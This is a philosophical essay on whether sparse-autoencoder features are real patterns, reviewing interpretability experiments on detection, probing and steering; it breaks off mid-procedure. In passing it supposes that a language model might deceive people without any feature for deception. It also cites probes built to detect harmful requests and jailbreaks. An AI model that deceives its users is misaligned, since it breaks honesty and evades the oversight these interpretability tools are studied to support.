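People who agree about how a sparse autoencoder works can still disagree about whether its features are real. Some researchers think that dictionaries recover the units a network computes with. Others see a dictionary as one convenient way of dividing up the activations. A philosopher who follows Ladyman and Ross would judge each feature separately, at its own scale and in its own domain. McAllister's general argument about patterns implies that no test can separate the real features from the rest. Experiments can settle only part of this disagreement, because it is partly about what their results would show.

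### Dictionaries recover the units a network uses

To continue a sentence in Arabic, a language model has to represent that the text is Arabic and keep this separate from everything else it represents at the same time. A direction in activation space is an efficient way to store this information, because each neuron in the next layer computes a weighted sum of its inputs and can read off a direction in a single step. On this view, a sparse autoencoder undoes superposition, and people can understand its features because they are the variables the network uses in its computation.

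The *strong feature hypothesis* is that networks represent everything they compute with as directions, and that each direction has a single meaning that people can understand in isolation. Someone who believes this can hope to list all the features of a network. A safety researcher could then check, for example, whether any feature stands for deceiving the user and what activates it. Supporters call this plan enumerative safety. Few researchers dispute a weaker hypothesis, that networks represent many properties as directions, but only the strong hypothesis would make a list of features a complete description of the network.

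In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) defend a related kind of realism. They hold that a network that generalises to new data contains an explanation of its own outputs, which consists of computations over learned representations. They call the ideal statement of that explanation the ur-explanation. A researcher's explanation is *explanatorily faithful* to the extent that the intermediate steps it describes match the network's activations at each layer. Matching the outputs isn't enough, since two programs can sort every list correctly with different algorithms.

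Ayonrinde and Jaburi use the philosopher Hilary Putnam's no-miracles argument to argue that there is an ur-explanation to be faithful to. Scientific theories accurately predict new phenomena, and this success would be a miracle if the theories were far from the truth. So our best theories are probably approximately true, and the things they mention, such as electrons, probably exist.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi use this argument twice. In the first use, the network itself takes the place of the theory. It compresses its training data and predicts new data very well, which would be miraculous if its internal representations corresponded to nothing in the world. In the second use, a researcher's explanation of the network takes the place of the theory. Suppose that the explanation predicts the activations at every layer very well, and that these activations really are representations. For the second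 condition they adapt three criteria from Jacqueline Harding:

- The activations carry information about some property of the input.
- The network uses this information, so removing it makes the network worse at its task.
- The activations can misrepresent. If a researcher copies in the information from another input, the network becomes more likely to treat the present input as having a property it lacks.

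They argue that it would then be a remarkable coincidence if such explanations routinely bore no resemblance to the ur-explanation. This argument is the best general answer to the worry that interpretability researchers are just telling plausible stories about networks, because it gives conditions that a mere story would probably not meet.

The weak step is inferring that a successful explanation is faithful. The no-miracles argument gets its force from novel predictions, but a sparse autoencoder is trained to reproduce activations, so it is unsurprising when it reproduces them on more text of the same kind. Correctly predicting the effects of interventions would be stronger evidence that the explanation is faithful.

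The number of explanations researchers try also matters. If ten of 1,000 candidate explanations are faithful, and all ten pass a test along with a tenth of the others, then only ten of the 109 that pass are faithful. Ayonrinde and Jaburi know of this problem. They cite a formal version of the no-miracles argument that avoids the base-rate fallacy in an earlier one, and they concede in a footnote that the tests researchers actually run may be much too weak to establish faithfulness.

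Even a sound no-miracles argument would not show that sparse-dictionary features are real. Ayonrinde and Jaburi conclude that the ur-explanation is unique, but the success of one explanation doesn't show that a different one would fail. They also leave open how networks represent features, and treat the idea that features are directions as an extra assumption of the sparse-autoencoder approach. So someone can accept that a network has its own variables and still think that dictionaries divide them up wrongly.

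### Dictionaries are useful ways of cutting up activation space

The interpretability researchers Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose compared dictionaries trained with different seeds and concluded in 2025 that a dictionary divides activation space in a practically useful way. They warned against reading it as a complete and universal list of the features the model really uses.

There is reason to expect this even without experiments. A researcher has to choose the dictionary size, the sparsity penalty and the activation rule, and nothing in the network determines these choices. Ayonrinde and Jaburi emphasize such choices, although they are realists. They point out that anyone who uses a sparse autoencoder assumes that features are sparse and linear, and that anyone who uses a TopK autoencoder also assumes that a feature is rarely both weakly active and important. They agree with Dmitry Vaintrob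 that people can interpret a network only at some scale of precision, and add that someone has to choose the measure of precision too.

A simple example shows how the training objective can favour the wrong units. Suppose a network represents coloured shapes with three colour directions and three shape directions, all perpendicular to each other and of length one. A red circle activates "red" and "circle" with strength 1 each. A dictionary with these six directions reproduces the activation exactly and pays an L1 penalty of 2λ. A dictionary with nine features can have a separate direction for each combination. Its "red circle" direction, also of length one, lies halfway between "red" and "circle", and it reproduces the same activation with a single strength:

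$$\mathbf{r}+\mathbf{c} \;=\; \sqrt{2}\,\cdot\frac{\mathbf{r}+\mathbf{c}}{\sqrt{2}}$$

The penalty is now only about 1.41λ. Neither dictionary makes any error, so the lower penalty leads training to the nine combinations. Each combination would be easy to label and would predict the right inputs, but the network's variables are the six features in the other dictionary. A larger dictionary would not help, because the extra room is what makes it possible to include the combinations.

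Critics of the strong feature hypothesis also argue that the world doesn't come divided into simple concepts. It isn't obvious whether "dog" is a simple concept or a compound of breeds, so it isn't obvious which of these a network "should" have a feature for. They also argue that a network may need internal variables with no counterpart in the text. For example, a program that repeats a step several times keeps a counter, which means nothing to someone who sees only the program's inputs and outputs. A dictionary might find such a variable if a network had one, but people who label features by looking at the text that activates them would probably dismiss it as noise.

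The argument that matters most for safety is that a system can know something without representing it explicitly. Dennett argued this about minds. If a chess player looked up a rule for how knights move, something in the player would still have to apply the rule, and this can't always involve looking up another rule. At some point the player must just move the knight correctly. A chess program that picks a move by searching many moves ahead stores its choice but may store no reason for it. A language model might likewise deceive people without having a feature for deception, in which case a complete list of its features would not reveal the danger.

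These arguments are strong against the claim that a dictionary is complete, but much weaker against the claim that any particular feature in it is real. The chess program's verdict is still an explicit variable, and the Arabic unit may be one too. A dictionary's usefulness also needs explaining. If it comes from features that support predictions about new text and about interventions, Ladyman and Ross would count this as a large part of what it takes to be real. Someone who prefers to speak only of usefulness can point to the coloured shapes, where all nine features predict well and still seem wrong. But they seem wrong because six simpler features predict just as well, and Ladyman and Ross's test is meant to detect this redundancy.

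### Some features are real relative to a scale and domain

A middle position is that some dictionary features are real patterns at a certain scale and in a certain domain, whether or not the dictionary is complete or unique. Its supporters can draw on a recent debate about grammar. In *How linguistics learned to stop worrying and love the language models*, Futrell and Mahowald (2026) discuss sentences such as "The keys to the cabinet are on the table", in which the verb has to agree with "keys" and not with the nearer noun. Language models handle such agreement well, but Futrell and Mahowald expect that the processes responsible are messy and only loosely match the linguist's notion of a grammatical subject. They still regard the grammatical subject as a real pattern, because an account of agreement that never mentioned subjects would be hopelessly complicated. They borrow an example from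 Dennett, in which aliens use atomic physics to predict correctly that a clump of atoms will move towards a coffee shop, but miss that the clump is a person who wants coffee.

Futrell and Mahowald place another level between the network's weights and the grammar. It consists of circuits that roughly compute, for example, whether a word is a singular subject. Dictionary features would belong at this level, and Futrell and Mahowald mention sparse autoencoders among the methods for studying it.

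The philosophers Ryan Nefdt and James Ladyman responded in a commentary, *The language of real patterns*. They note that philosophers have since applied Dennett's idea well beyond the mind. David Wallace has used it for fluid mechanics, Margarida Hermida for biological classification, and Nefdt for language. In each case there must be some *modal structure*, meaning facts about what would happen under various conditions as well as what does happen.

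Nefdt and Ladyman add two lessons from the study of scientific models. A model can represent modal structure approximately and incompletely, and several models can represent different aspects of the same domain. They don't discuss dictionaries, but both lessons apply. A dictionary that reconstructs activations imperfectly may still capture some of the structure, and so may two dictionaries that differ in detail. For example, a small dictionary's feature for the word "the" and a large dictionary's feature for "the" in mathematical text could both be real, provided each supports predictions that the other doesn't.

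Nefdt and Ladyman mainly object that Futrell and Mahowald never say whether the patterns are in what speakers and models produce or in the cognition behind it. Nefdt and Ladyman also doubt the comparison between language and the Game of Life. In the Game of Life, complexity emerges from simple, discrete rules, whereas in Futrell and Mahowald's account a neat grammar emerges from a messy network. If language were like the Game of Life, formal grammar would describe the underlying rules, and its structures would not be emergent patterns.

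In their reply, *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* (2026), Futrell and Mahowald say that beliefs are a better comparison than gliders. People believe that the moon isn't made of cheese even if they have never thought about it, so probably nothing in the head consistently corresponds to a belief. But beliefs still help us predict what people do. A pattern can therefore be real without matching any single mechanism in the system that produces it.

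This is a reasonable defence of grammar, but it doesn't carry over to dictionary features. If the grammatical subject can be real without any matching mechanism, its being real is no evidence that a unit labelled "subject" is a real feature of the network. That second claim is about the network, so Nefdt and Ladyman's question must have an answer for each feature. A unit could follow a real pattern in English while the model produces the right verbs by other means.

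Futrell and Mahowald are cautious about what researchers will find inside models. They imagine a neuron that is positive exactly when one word *c-commands* another (a relation between positions in a sentence's tree structure) and say no experiment would ever give such a clean result. If a search for c-command failed, the method might be at fault, models might not use c-command, or people might not use it either. They also report that models represent subjects by degrees, treating the subject of a passive sentence as less of a subject than the subject of an active transitive one. A feature that is only on or off would lose this difference in degree. In their reply, they add that an overly flexible interpretability method can find structure that isn't there, and they expect less tidy answers than Raphaël Millière, another commentator, does.

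The middle position risks excusing any failure. Whenever a feature stops working on a new kind of text, its defender can say that the text lies outside the domain. If the domain shrinks to the cases the researcher has already seen, the feature supports no predictions and is no longer projectible. Anyone who claims that a feature is real in a domain should therefore be able to specify the domain before checking where the feature works.

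### No test separates real patterns from the rest

McAllister starts from a fact of arithmetic. Any dataset *E* is the sum of any pattern *A* of the same length and a remainder:

$$E(x) = A(x) + R_A(x)$$

The numbers 5, 7, 4, 8 contain the pattern 6, 6, 6, 6 with the noise −1, 1, −2, 2. They also contain the pattern 100, 0, 100, 0 with the noise −95, 7, −96, 8. The second pattern comes with much more noise, but pattern and noise still add up exactly to the original numbers.

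The same holds for neural networks, which McAllister doesn't discuss. For any direction $\mathbf{v}$ of length one, a network's activations are the sum of a part along that direction and everything else:

$$\mathbf{x} = (\mathbf{v}\cdot\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{v} + \mathbf{r}$$

This is true of both the Arabic unit's direction and a random direction. A sparse autoencoder also splits activations into a pattern (the reconstruction) and noise (the error). The researcher influences how much ends up as noise by setting the sparsity penalty. Two dictionaries trained from different seeds are two such splits, and it is unclear why one should have a better claim to reality than the other.

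Anyone who thinks that only some patterns reflect structures in the world needs a criterion for distinguishing them from the others. According to McAllister, the criterion has to pick out a difference that is detectable in the data. Nineteenth-century physicists, for example, distinguished the current that arises when a magnet moves past a conductor from the one that arises when the conductor moves past the magnet. Einstein noted that the measurements were the same in both cases, and treated them as one phenomenon. McAllister adds that the criterion can't assume in advance which structures the world contains or depend on anybody's choices. A rule that only patterns with less than 10% noise are real would depend on such a choice, because the threshold is a convention.

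McAllister thinks projectibility fails these conditions. Suppose that two patterns both appear in some data with a noise level of *n*%. In later data, one has the same noise level and the other a higher one. The second pattern is still present in the later data, so calling it unreal because it failed to project would make *n*% the boundary of reality. McAllister also imagines a dataset of all the observations ever made. It contains every possible pattern at some noise level, and the order in which scientists checked the patterns can't affect which of them are real.

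Compression is no better a test of whether a pattern is real. Suppose a structure in the world produces a pattern *P*, and nothing produces a bogus pattern *Q*. In one experiment, *P* gives the shortest description of the data. In a second, the structure still produces *P*, but the background causes, and therefore the noise, are different. One can choose the noise so that *Q* now gives the shortest description. The verdict on *P* changes even though the structure that produces it is the same.

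McAllister therefore concludes that all patterns are real, arguing that because the world causes the whole of a dataset, something in the world must cause each component of it. Data that one scientist treats as noise is often evidence for another. Astronomers studying the spectra of stars used to disregard the lines added by ozone in the Earth's atmosphere. In 2005 Elizabeth Griffin used these lines to study how ozone levels had changed during the twentieth century. Scientists still have to choose which patterns to study, but on this view they choose according to their interests, and the patterns they ignore are real too. A researcher who treats a dictionary's error as noise could be making the astronomers' mistake, since the error may contain features that a later dictionary picks up.

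### How far these objections reach

The objection to projectibility overlooks a threshold that isn't arbitrary, which is how well one can predict without the pattern. Someone who expects the sequence 5, 7, 4, 8 to continue with 100, 0, 100, 0 will probably do far worse than someone who always guesses 6. Dennett's requirement of better-than-chance prediction, which McAllister himself reports, sets the threshold at zero gain rather than at *n*% noise. One must still choose whether "without the pattern" means guessing at random or using known frequencies, but this is a smaller choice than picking a noise level. The order of discovery indeed doesn't matter for the dataset of all observations, but it does matter whether someone adjusted the pattern to fit the cases it predicts. One can check this by finding patterns in one part of the data and testing them on the rest.

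The argument about compression also has a gap. *Q* can shorten the description of the second dataset only if that dataset follows *Q* to some extent. Unless this is a coincidence, which becomes unlikely as the data grow, either the original structure or the new background causes must produce it. If the background causes do, *Q* is no longer bogus in the second dataset, and the test should give a different result. *P* also doesn't become unreal just because another pattern compresses the data better, unless only the best pattern counts as real.

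It is true that noise can hide a pattern. Suppose a pattern and the noise around it both follow a bell curve, with variances *S* and *N*. Knowing the pattern then saves this many bits per item:

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\log_2\!\left(1+\frac{S}{N}\right)$$

If the noise is as strong as the pattern, the pattern saves half a bit per item, so one that takes 16,000 bits to describe produces a net saving after 32,000 items. If the noise has a hundred times the variance of the pattern, a net saving takes about 2.2 million items. More noise increases the amount of data needed but doesn't change the eventual result, so a feature that produces no net saving in a small sample may do so in a larger one.

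McAllister's direct argument proves less than it seems to, because the causes of a total needn't include a cause for each part of every possible split. A restaurant bill of 10 pounds has a cause, and we can write it as 1,000 pounds minus 990 pounds, but nobody ordered 1,000 pounds' worth of food. For neural networks the argument has a different weakness. Every direction does have a cause, because the text and the weights determine the activations and therefore the part along any direction. But we learn so little about a direction from this that researchers who ask whether a feature is real must mean something more.

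One possible criterion for a real pattern is that it supports counterfactuals. Nefdt and Ladyman's point about modal structure suggests this reply to McAllister, though they were not responding to him. Two patterns may fit every observation so far but imply different results if someone changed the system. Suppose a researcher tosses a coin for each token and records the results as if they were the strengths of a feature. This record is a legitimate pattern in McAllister's sense, but it can't be used to predict how the network would respond to any change.

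A random direction is a harder case, because pushing the activations far enough along almost any direction will change the output, so almost any direction has some counterfactual support. A good feature has to offer more, such as a single short description of its effect that holds in many contexts. McAllister could correctly answer that the results of interventions are only more data, which people can again split however they like, but only some of those splits will help to predict the result of the next intervention.

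Franklin and Robertson, in *Emerging into the Rainforest*, offer a stricter criterion. They want to admit viruses, trout and turkeys to Ross's rainforest and keep out "trout-turkeys", each of which is the sum of a trout and a turkey. In their account, an entity is emergent, and therefore real, if it takes part in dependencies that are novel and that *screen off* lower-level details. For example, whether the water in a kettle boils depends on how its molecules move. But once we know the temperature (at normal pressure), further details about the molecules make no difference. We can put this roughly in terms of probabilities, with *Y* for boiling, *T* for temperature and *M* for the molecular details:

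$$P(Y\mid M)\neq P(Y), \qquad P(Y\mid T,M)=P(Y\mid T)$$

Franklin and Robertson call the first part unconditional relevance and the second conditional irrelevance. An entity can meet both conditions even if a lower-level theory fully explains it. Viruses, for example, are real even though biologists can explain them in terms of amino acids. By the same reasoning, being a combination of neurons would not make a dictionary feature any less real.

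To apply this to the Arabic unit, let *Y* be whether the model predicts an Arabic character next, *T* the strength of the unit and *M* the full list of activations. We then compare tokens on which the unit is equally strong but the other activations differ. If the model is about equally likely to predict an Arabic character after each of them, the unit screens off the other activations from the prediction. The record of coin tosses would fail this test, because the activations matter just as much once we know how the coin landed. A random direction would very probably fail too. A neuron that responds to both Korean text and HTTP requests is rather like a trout-turkey, because knowing that it is active doesn't tell us which of the two is present, and what comes next depends heavily on which it is.

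No feature is likely to pass perfectly, so someone has to decide how much remaining influence to allow and which outcome *Y* to look at. McAllister would object to both decisions. Franklin and Robertson also assume that there are genuine laws and causes above the fundamental level. McAllister rules out assumptions of this kind from the start, so their criterion begs the question against a determined sceptic.

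Interpretability researchers, however, are in a better position than McAllister's metaphysician. They don't have to infer from patterns alone that there is a causal structure, because the network's code specifies every step of the computation and they can change any step. But they don't know which short descriptions of this structure work. McAllister's arguments show that a claim that a feature is real needs a stated outcome, a baseline and a coding scheme, but not that a random direction is as good as any other.

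### Too strict or too lax

McAllister thinks Ladyman and Ross's redundancy clause allows only one real pattern per dataset. Suñé and Martínez make the opposite complaint, using a padded string to show that the clause lets in patterns that are half noise. The two complaints rest on different ideas of what a rival pattern has to do.

In McAllister's framework, every pattern encodes the whole dataset because its noise term supplies whatever the pattern leaves out. Any two patterns in the same data are therefore rivals, and the more economical one eliminates the other. In Suñé and Martínez's version, a rival has to produce the whole dataset by itself, so almost no patterns are eliminated.

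McAllister's example of the sea surface, which can be described as an ellipsoid or as a more complicated pattern of hills and valleys, shows the difference. If a pattern doesn't have to encode the noise, the ellipsoid already encodes the data and the hills are redundant. If it does, the ellipsoid can't reproduce the measurements, so it can't rule out any other pattern, including a version of the hills with random digits attached. Suñé and Martínez repair the test by considering what a pattern adds once we have a simpler one. Their version keeps the hills because they add something to the ellipsoid, and rejects the random digits because they add nothing to the hills.

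Under McAllister's reading, we would have to choose between a coarse feature and the finer ones that a larger dictionary splits it into. The literal 2007 clause would probably count them all as real, including ones with useless additions. The repaired clause can count the coarse feature as real along with the finer ones that add information, so it is the only one of the three that fits the middle position.

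### Where the views part

The views differ on four points that experiments can address, one of which is prediction. People who think dictionaries recover the network's units expect features to predict what the network does on new inputs and under interventions, because they think the features are part of how the network produces its behavior. People who claim only that features are useful expect them to succeed on some tasks and fail on others. On McAllister's view, a failed prediction only changes the noise level we assign to a pattern.

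The views also differ on redundancy. If a network has a single correct list of features, other descriptions should be longer or leave something out. If dictionaries are merely convenient, many other descriptions should be about as short, and some may not use a dictionary at all. On the middle view, each feature must add something to the simpler descriptions available at its own scale.

The views also differ on recurrence across training runs and datasets. A complete list of a network's units shouldn't depend on the autoencoder's seed, so large differences between runs are a serious problem for the strong feature hypothesis. Such differences are expected if Paulo and Belrose are right. Someone who holds the middle position can accept them, but should check whether a missing feature has left some trace in the other dictionary and whether a change of data has changed the domain.

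Recurrence across models is a separate question, because a network could have units that no other network shares. Ayonrinde and Jaburi suggest that predictors should converge on the true structure of the data as they improve. Futrell and Mahowald give a similar reason to expect convergence, that a hard problem with many constraints has few solutions, while an easy one such as sorting numbers has many. In a commentary on their article, Philip Resnik replies that sharks and dolphins both have to catch prey but do it differently, sharks by sensing electric fields and dolphins by echolocation.

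## Does a feature support predictions about new inputs and interventions?

Ladyman and Ross's first condition requires a pattern to support correct inferences about cases that weren't used to find it. These inferences are stronger evidence when the new cases differ more from the original ones. For example, someone could use the label "mentions of living rooms" to predict which passages will activate a feature in a fresh sample of the same kind of text. They could also predict the feature's activity on a different kind of text, such as French, or what the model will do if a researcher changes the feature's strength.

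A correct prediction about the fresh sample shows that the label captures a regularity beyond the passages that suggested it, though this regularity may exist only in the language. Correct predictions about other kinds of text show how far the regularity extends. Only correct predictions about interventions show that the model's behaviour depends on the feature.

### Predicting activity from a label

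The label test in *SAEBench* is a form of *detection scoring*, in which a judge model uses a feature's label to pick out the passages that activate the feature. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2024) introduced this method because it takes less compute than predicting the feature's exact strength on every token. In that paper's version, half of the 200 test passages activate the feature, so guessing gives a score of about 0.5. The activating passages cover the whole range from weak to strong activity.

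For a dictionary of 131,000 features from the model Gemma 2 9B, the median score was 0.74 on one collection of web text and 0.76 on another. Labels assigned at random scored 0.51, and labels for an untrained dictionary scored 0.54. So a typical label supports better-than-chance predictions, which is all that Aames requires.

The predictions are less useful than 0.74 suggests, because most features are active on less than 0.1% of the data. Suppose a feature is active in one passage in a thousand, and that the judge is wrong 26% of the time about both active and inactive passages. The share of the judge's picks that really activate the feature is then:

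$$\frac{0.74\times 0.001}{0.74\times 0.001+0.26\times 0.999}\approx 0.003$$

This is nearly three times better than picking passages at random, but almost every pick is wrong. The true figure is higher if the judge mostly errs by missing active passages. Paulo and colleagues also point out that random inactive passages make the test too easy. These passages rarely contain the word that activates the feature, so the test can miss errors like the one Gao and colleagues found in the label "the word stop".

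An example from Paulo and colleagues shows how much the choice of passages matters. A label based on the passages that activated a feature most strongly described buffers, meaning things that separate or protect. A label based on passages from the whole range of activation added "buff" and the television character Buffy, and raised the detection score from 0.74 to 0.93. The feature seems to respond to a string of letters at least as much as to a concept.

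A score for a single feature is also unreliable. Van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, scored about 250 features repeatedly while changing one part of the procedure at a time. Average detection scores hardly moved, staying between 0.655 and 0.688 across four collections of text for the small model Pythia-160M. To see whether the same features kept scoring well, they used the intraclass correlation:

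$$\mathrm{ICC}=\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{between}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{between}}+\sigma^2_{\text{within}}}$$

The numerator is the variance between features, and $\sigma^2_{\text{within}}$ is the variance in one feature's score when the procedure changes. An ICC of 1 means each feature always gets the same score, and an ICC near 0 means the differences between features are mostly noise. When only the random draw of activating passages changed, the ICC for detection was 0.18 in Pythia-160M and 0.07 in a larger model, Apertus-8B. Detection was still the most stable of the four scoring methods overall.

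This is a bigger problem for a test of individual features than for a claim about a whole dictionary. If the errors in different draws are independent, averaging about 14 draws would raise the ICC from 0.18 to 0.75, which van der Ben and colleagues count as good. The larger model would need about 40 draws. A single detection score is therefore weak evidence that a particular feature is projectible, even though the average score across features is good evidence that many are.

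### Features of a network that has learned nothing

If good labels come from what a network learned in training, they should disappear when the network has learned nothing. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested this on the Pythia language models, which have 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained TopK dictionaries on each model and on several random versions of it. One version replaced every weight matrix with random numbers of the same mean and variance. Another kept only the trained embeddings, which are the vectors that represent tokens, and another was the model before training.

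They also included a control that should fail. It kept the model's trained weights but gave every occurrence of a token a new random vector, so the inputs carried no information about which words were in the text. For each dictionary, a language model labelled 100 features and judged whether marked tokens in a passage fitted the label, a variant of detection called fuzzing. In the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, while the control scored close to chance.

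Bricken and colleagues had found the opposite in a one-layer model, where label scores clearly separated the trained network from a random one. The two results are compatible because Heap and colleagues also found lower scores for random versions of the smaller models, and the gap narrowed as the models grew.

A random network can have readable features because a given token enters it as the same vector every time. Suppose the input is a sum of sparse features $\mathbf{z}$ along the columns of a matrix $D$, plus noise $\boldsymbol{\varepsilon}$. Multiplying by any weight matrix $W$ gives:

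$$W\mathbf{x}=W(D\mathbf{z}+\boldsymbol{\varepsilon})=(WD)\mathbf{z}+W\boldsymbol{\varepsilon}$$

The directions are now the columns of $WD$, but a dictionary can still find the same sparse features. Heap and colleagues found some evidence in toy models that random layers can even make their inputs sparser. They left open which explanation accounts for the language-model results.

Most of the listed features from random networks are tied to one token. A feature in layer 12 of the untrained 6.9-billion-parameter model was active on "trainers", whether the word meant tennis coaches, medical training devices or running shoes. Another was active on "papers". Such a feature is projectible, since one can use it to predict the random network's activations on new text, but it projects a pattern in the text that the network happens to preserve. A good label therefore can't show whether a pattern lies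 in the language or in the trained computation.

Heap and colleagues do not claim that trained networks contain only features like these. They measured how widely each feature's activity spreads over different tokens:

$$H=-\sum_t p_t\log p_t$$

Here $p_t$ is the share of the feature's total activity that falls on token $t$ in its strongest examples. A feature active on only one token has an $H$ of zero. In trained models $H$ rose from layer to layer, while in random models it tended to stay lower. Only the trained models had features that combined a high $H$ with a good label, so these features are the best candidates for patterns in what the network has learned. However, a wide spread over tokens isn't evidence that the network uses a feature.

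### Predicting properties of new text

Researchers have also used *probes* to test whether features carry information that people want. A probe is a simple classifier that predicts some property of the text, such as whether a sentence is grammatical, from a network's activations. In sparse probing, the classifier uses only a few dictionary features instead of all the activations. If features match meaningful properties, such a probe should need fewer examples and be less likely to rely on coincidences in the training data.

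Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, tested this on 113 yes-or-no tasks, mainly with Gemma 2 9B. For each task, they trained probes on the 16 or 128 features whose average strength differed most between the two classes. They compared these probes with five ordinary methods applied directly to the activations, including logistic regression and small neural networks. They scored each method by AUC, the probability that it ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, so guessing gives 0.5.

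A fair comparison must not use the test results to choose the winner, so they imagined a practitioner who picks the method with the best score on separate validation data. They asked whether this practitioner does better when sparse probes are among the options. With plenty of balanced data, the practitioner picked a sparse probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and average performance fell slightly. Sparse probes didn't help on average when examples were scarce or one class was rare. They also did worse than logistic regression when some training labels were wrong.

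Some apparent successes of feature-based probes depended on weak baselines. Probes that used each feature's strongest activation anywhere in the passage beat baseline methods on 19.6% of 60 tasks when the baselines used only the last token, but on 8.7% when the baselines could also use the whole passage.

A feature that predicts less well than logistic regression can still meet the first condition, which requires only better-than-chance prediction. Its poorer performance matters more for usefulness, and perhaps for redundancy. How features behave on new kinds of text bears directly on projectibility. Kantamneni and colleagues built eight tests of this, for example by changing the language of the examples or replacing historical figures with cartoon characters. Sparse probes often lost more accuracy than logistic regression did.

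In one task the probe had to detect the phrase "living room". A single feature did this with an AUC of 0.99 in English, but only 0.64 after translation into French. When the researchers translated the phrase into 15 languages, the feature was most active on the English version and inactive on the French one. The label "mentions of living rooms" is therefore too broad. A narrower label, "the English phrase for a living room", would fit these results, and the feature may well be real in that domain. But if the label is narrowed only after seeing the French result, it needs to be tested again on new cases.

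A feature can also predict a property through an artifact of the dataset. In a collection of human and ChatGPT texts, one feature separated the two with an AUC of 0.82, but it was mostly active on full stops. The ChatGPT texts more often ended in a full stop, and the human texts more often ended in a space. The feature would still separate new texts from the same collection, but it would fail if someone trimmed the endings.

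A well-known set of sentences labelled as grammatical or ungrammatical provided a more favourable case. One feature seemed to be active on ungrammatical text, and some of the sentences where it differed from the official labels really were ungrammatical. The majority vote of three language models differed from the labels on 25% of a sample of 1,000 sentences. On those sentences, the feature matched the majority vote much better than logistic regression did, presumably because the autoencoder had never seen the faulty labels. The feature must have done worse on the other sentences, since overall accuracy was about the same, but it still tracked something about grammar that the labels missed.

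A Google DeepMind team, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, published a similar negative result in 2025. They wanted to use probes to detect harmful intent in users' requests, including requests with kinds of jailbreak (wording meant to get around a model's safeguards) absent from the training data. According to *Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks*, they had expected sparse probes to pick up fewer accidental cues, but ordinary linear probes performed almost perfectly and the sparse ones did worse. Partly because of this result, the team gave fundamental research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority.

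Newer work suggests that success at sparse probing would have been weak evidence for a dictionary's features. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) kept the trained network but fixed parts of the dictionary at random values. One variant fixed the features' directions, so training could adjust only the activation rules. Another fixed the encoder's weights, so training could adjust only the activation thresholds and the directions. For each concept, they then picked the single feature, out of 73,728, that best separated it. The fully trained dictionary and the one with random directions both reached an accuracy of 0.70, and the one with the random encoder reached 0.65.

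With so many features to choose from, some will match a concept by chance. This result lends some support to McAllister's view, because even a rule built on a random direction can yield better-than-chance predictions about new text. A good probing score is therefore not enough to establish that trained features are real patterns, although the result does not show that they are random.

Peng, Movva and colleagues suggest in *Position* (2026) that the negative results come from testing dictionaries on the wrong task. They argue that dictionaries may be poor tools for acting on concepts people already know, but are especially good at discovering concepts nobody had thought to look for. This seems right about many of the experiments above, since anyone who can label examples of harmful intent can train a probe for it directly. But predictions based on a newly discovered concept still have to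 work on new cases.

### Changing a feature and watching the output

A researcher can *steer* a model by pushing its activations along a direction while it generates text. If a feature's label describes what the model does with the feature, strengthening a feature labelled "mentions of living rooms" should produce more text about living rooms. *AxBench* (2025), a benchmark by Wu and colleagues, compared ways of steering models towards given concepts. A language model wrote the example texts by answering ordinary instructions while working a concept into each answer. Even simple baselines steered better than sparse autoencoders.

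A poor result here could mean that the features have little effect, or that their labels don't describe the effect they have. Most labels are based on the text that activates a feature, and nobody has checked them against the model's output. Paulo and colleagues found a feature in Gemma 2 9B that made the model write words associated with reputation. The label based on its activating text had a detection score of only 0.6, because no simple description fit that text.

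They therefore proposed *intervention scoring*, with labels that describe a feature's effect. Let $z$ be the label, $i$ text that the model wrote under the intervention, and $g$ text it wrote without it. The score is:

$$S=\mathbb{E}\big[\log p(z\mid i)-\log p(z\mid g)\big]$$

A judge model supplies the probabilities, so $S$ is high if the altered text makes the label much easier to guess. A hard enough push in any direction could make the model repeat one word, which would be very easy to describe, so Paulo and colleagues compared only interventions that changed the model's next-token probabilities by the same amount.

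Dictionary features had higher intervention scores than random ones, especially under stronger interventions. Almost any direction has some effect, so this comparison is some of the better evidence that features have describable effects of their own. But across features, intervention scores had a slight negative correlation with fuzzing scores, so a good label for what activates a feature does not indicate that its effect is easy to describe.

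In a follow-up on steering, *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) chose and labelled features with a procedure that used supervision. They came close to *AxBench*'s reference result for LoRA, a standard way of retraining a model by adding small weight matrices. When they used only the interpretability-based parts of their procedure, the chosen features were surprisingly good at causing what their labels described. So the poor scores in *AxBench* were at least partly due to the choice of features and labels.

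The features were selected for how well they steer, so this result shows that a dictionary contains good steering features, not that a typical feature is one. The result still matters for Ladyman and Ross's test because the test applies to each feature separately.

### Interchange interventions

Researchers who steer a model usually push a feature well beyond its normal range and then check whether the output is about the right topic. They can test the feature more exactly if they can state what it does in a computation. In *Keeping it real* (2026), a commentary on Futrell and Mahowald's article, the philosopher Raphaël Millière argues that "real pattern" is too broad a category for this purpose because many stable statistical regularities qualify, and that the patterns that should interest linguists are algorithms, the step-by-step procedures that a network carries out.

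Millière uses *causal abstraction* to make this testable. It treats both the network and the proposed algorithm as causal models. The algorithm has a few variables, such as whether the subject is singular or plural, while the network has thousands of activations. A *mapping* states which part of the activations corresponds to each variable. On this account, the network carries out the algorithm if changing the part that corresponds to a variable has the same result as changing that variable in the algorithm.

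The main tool for testing such claims is the *interchange intervention*, which copies part of the network's state from one input into another. Suppose the algorithm chooses between "is", "are", "was" and "were" by combining the number of the subject with the tense, and that someone proposes a dictionary feature as the place where the network stores the subject's number. The test would go as follows:

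1. Choose a base input, "Yesterday, the key to the cabinets", after which the model should predict "was". Choose a source input with a plural subject and a different tense, "Today, the keys to the cabinet", after which it should predict "are".
2. Run the model on the source and record the feature's strength, $f_{\text{source}}$.
3. Run the model on the base, but replace the feature's strength with the recorded one and leave everything else in that layer alone. If $\mathbf{h}$ is the list of activations and $\mathbf{d}$ the feature's direction, this means setting $\mathbf{h}'=\mathbf{h}_{\text{base}}+(f_{\text{source}}-f_{\text{base}})\,\mathbf{d}$.
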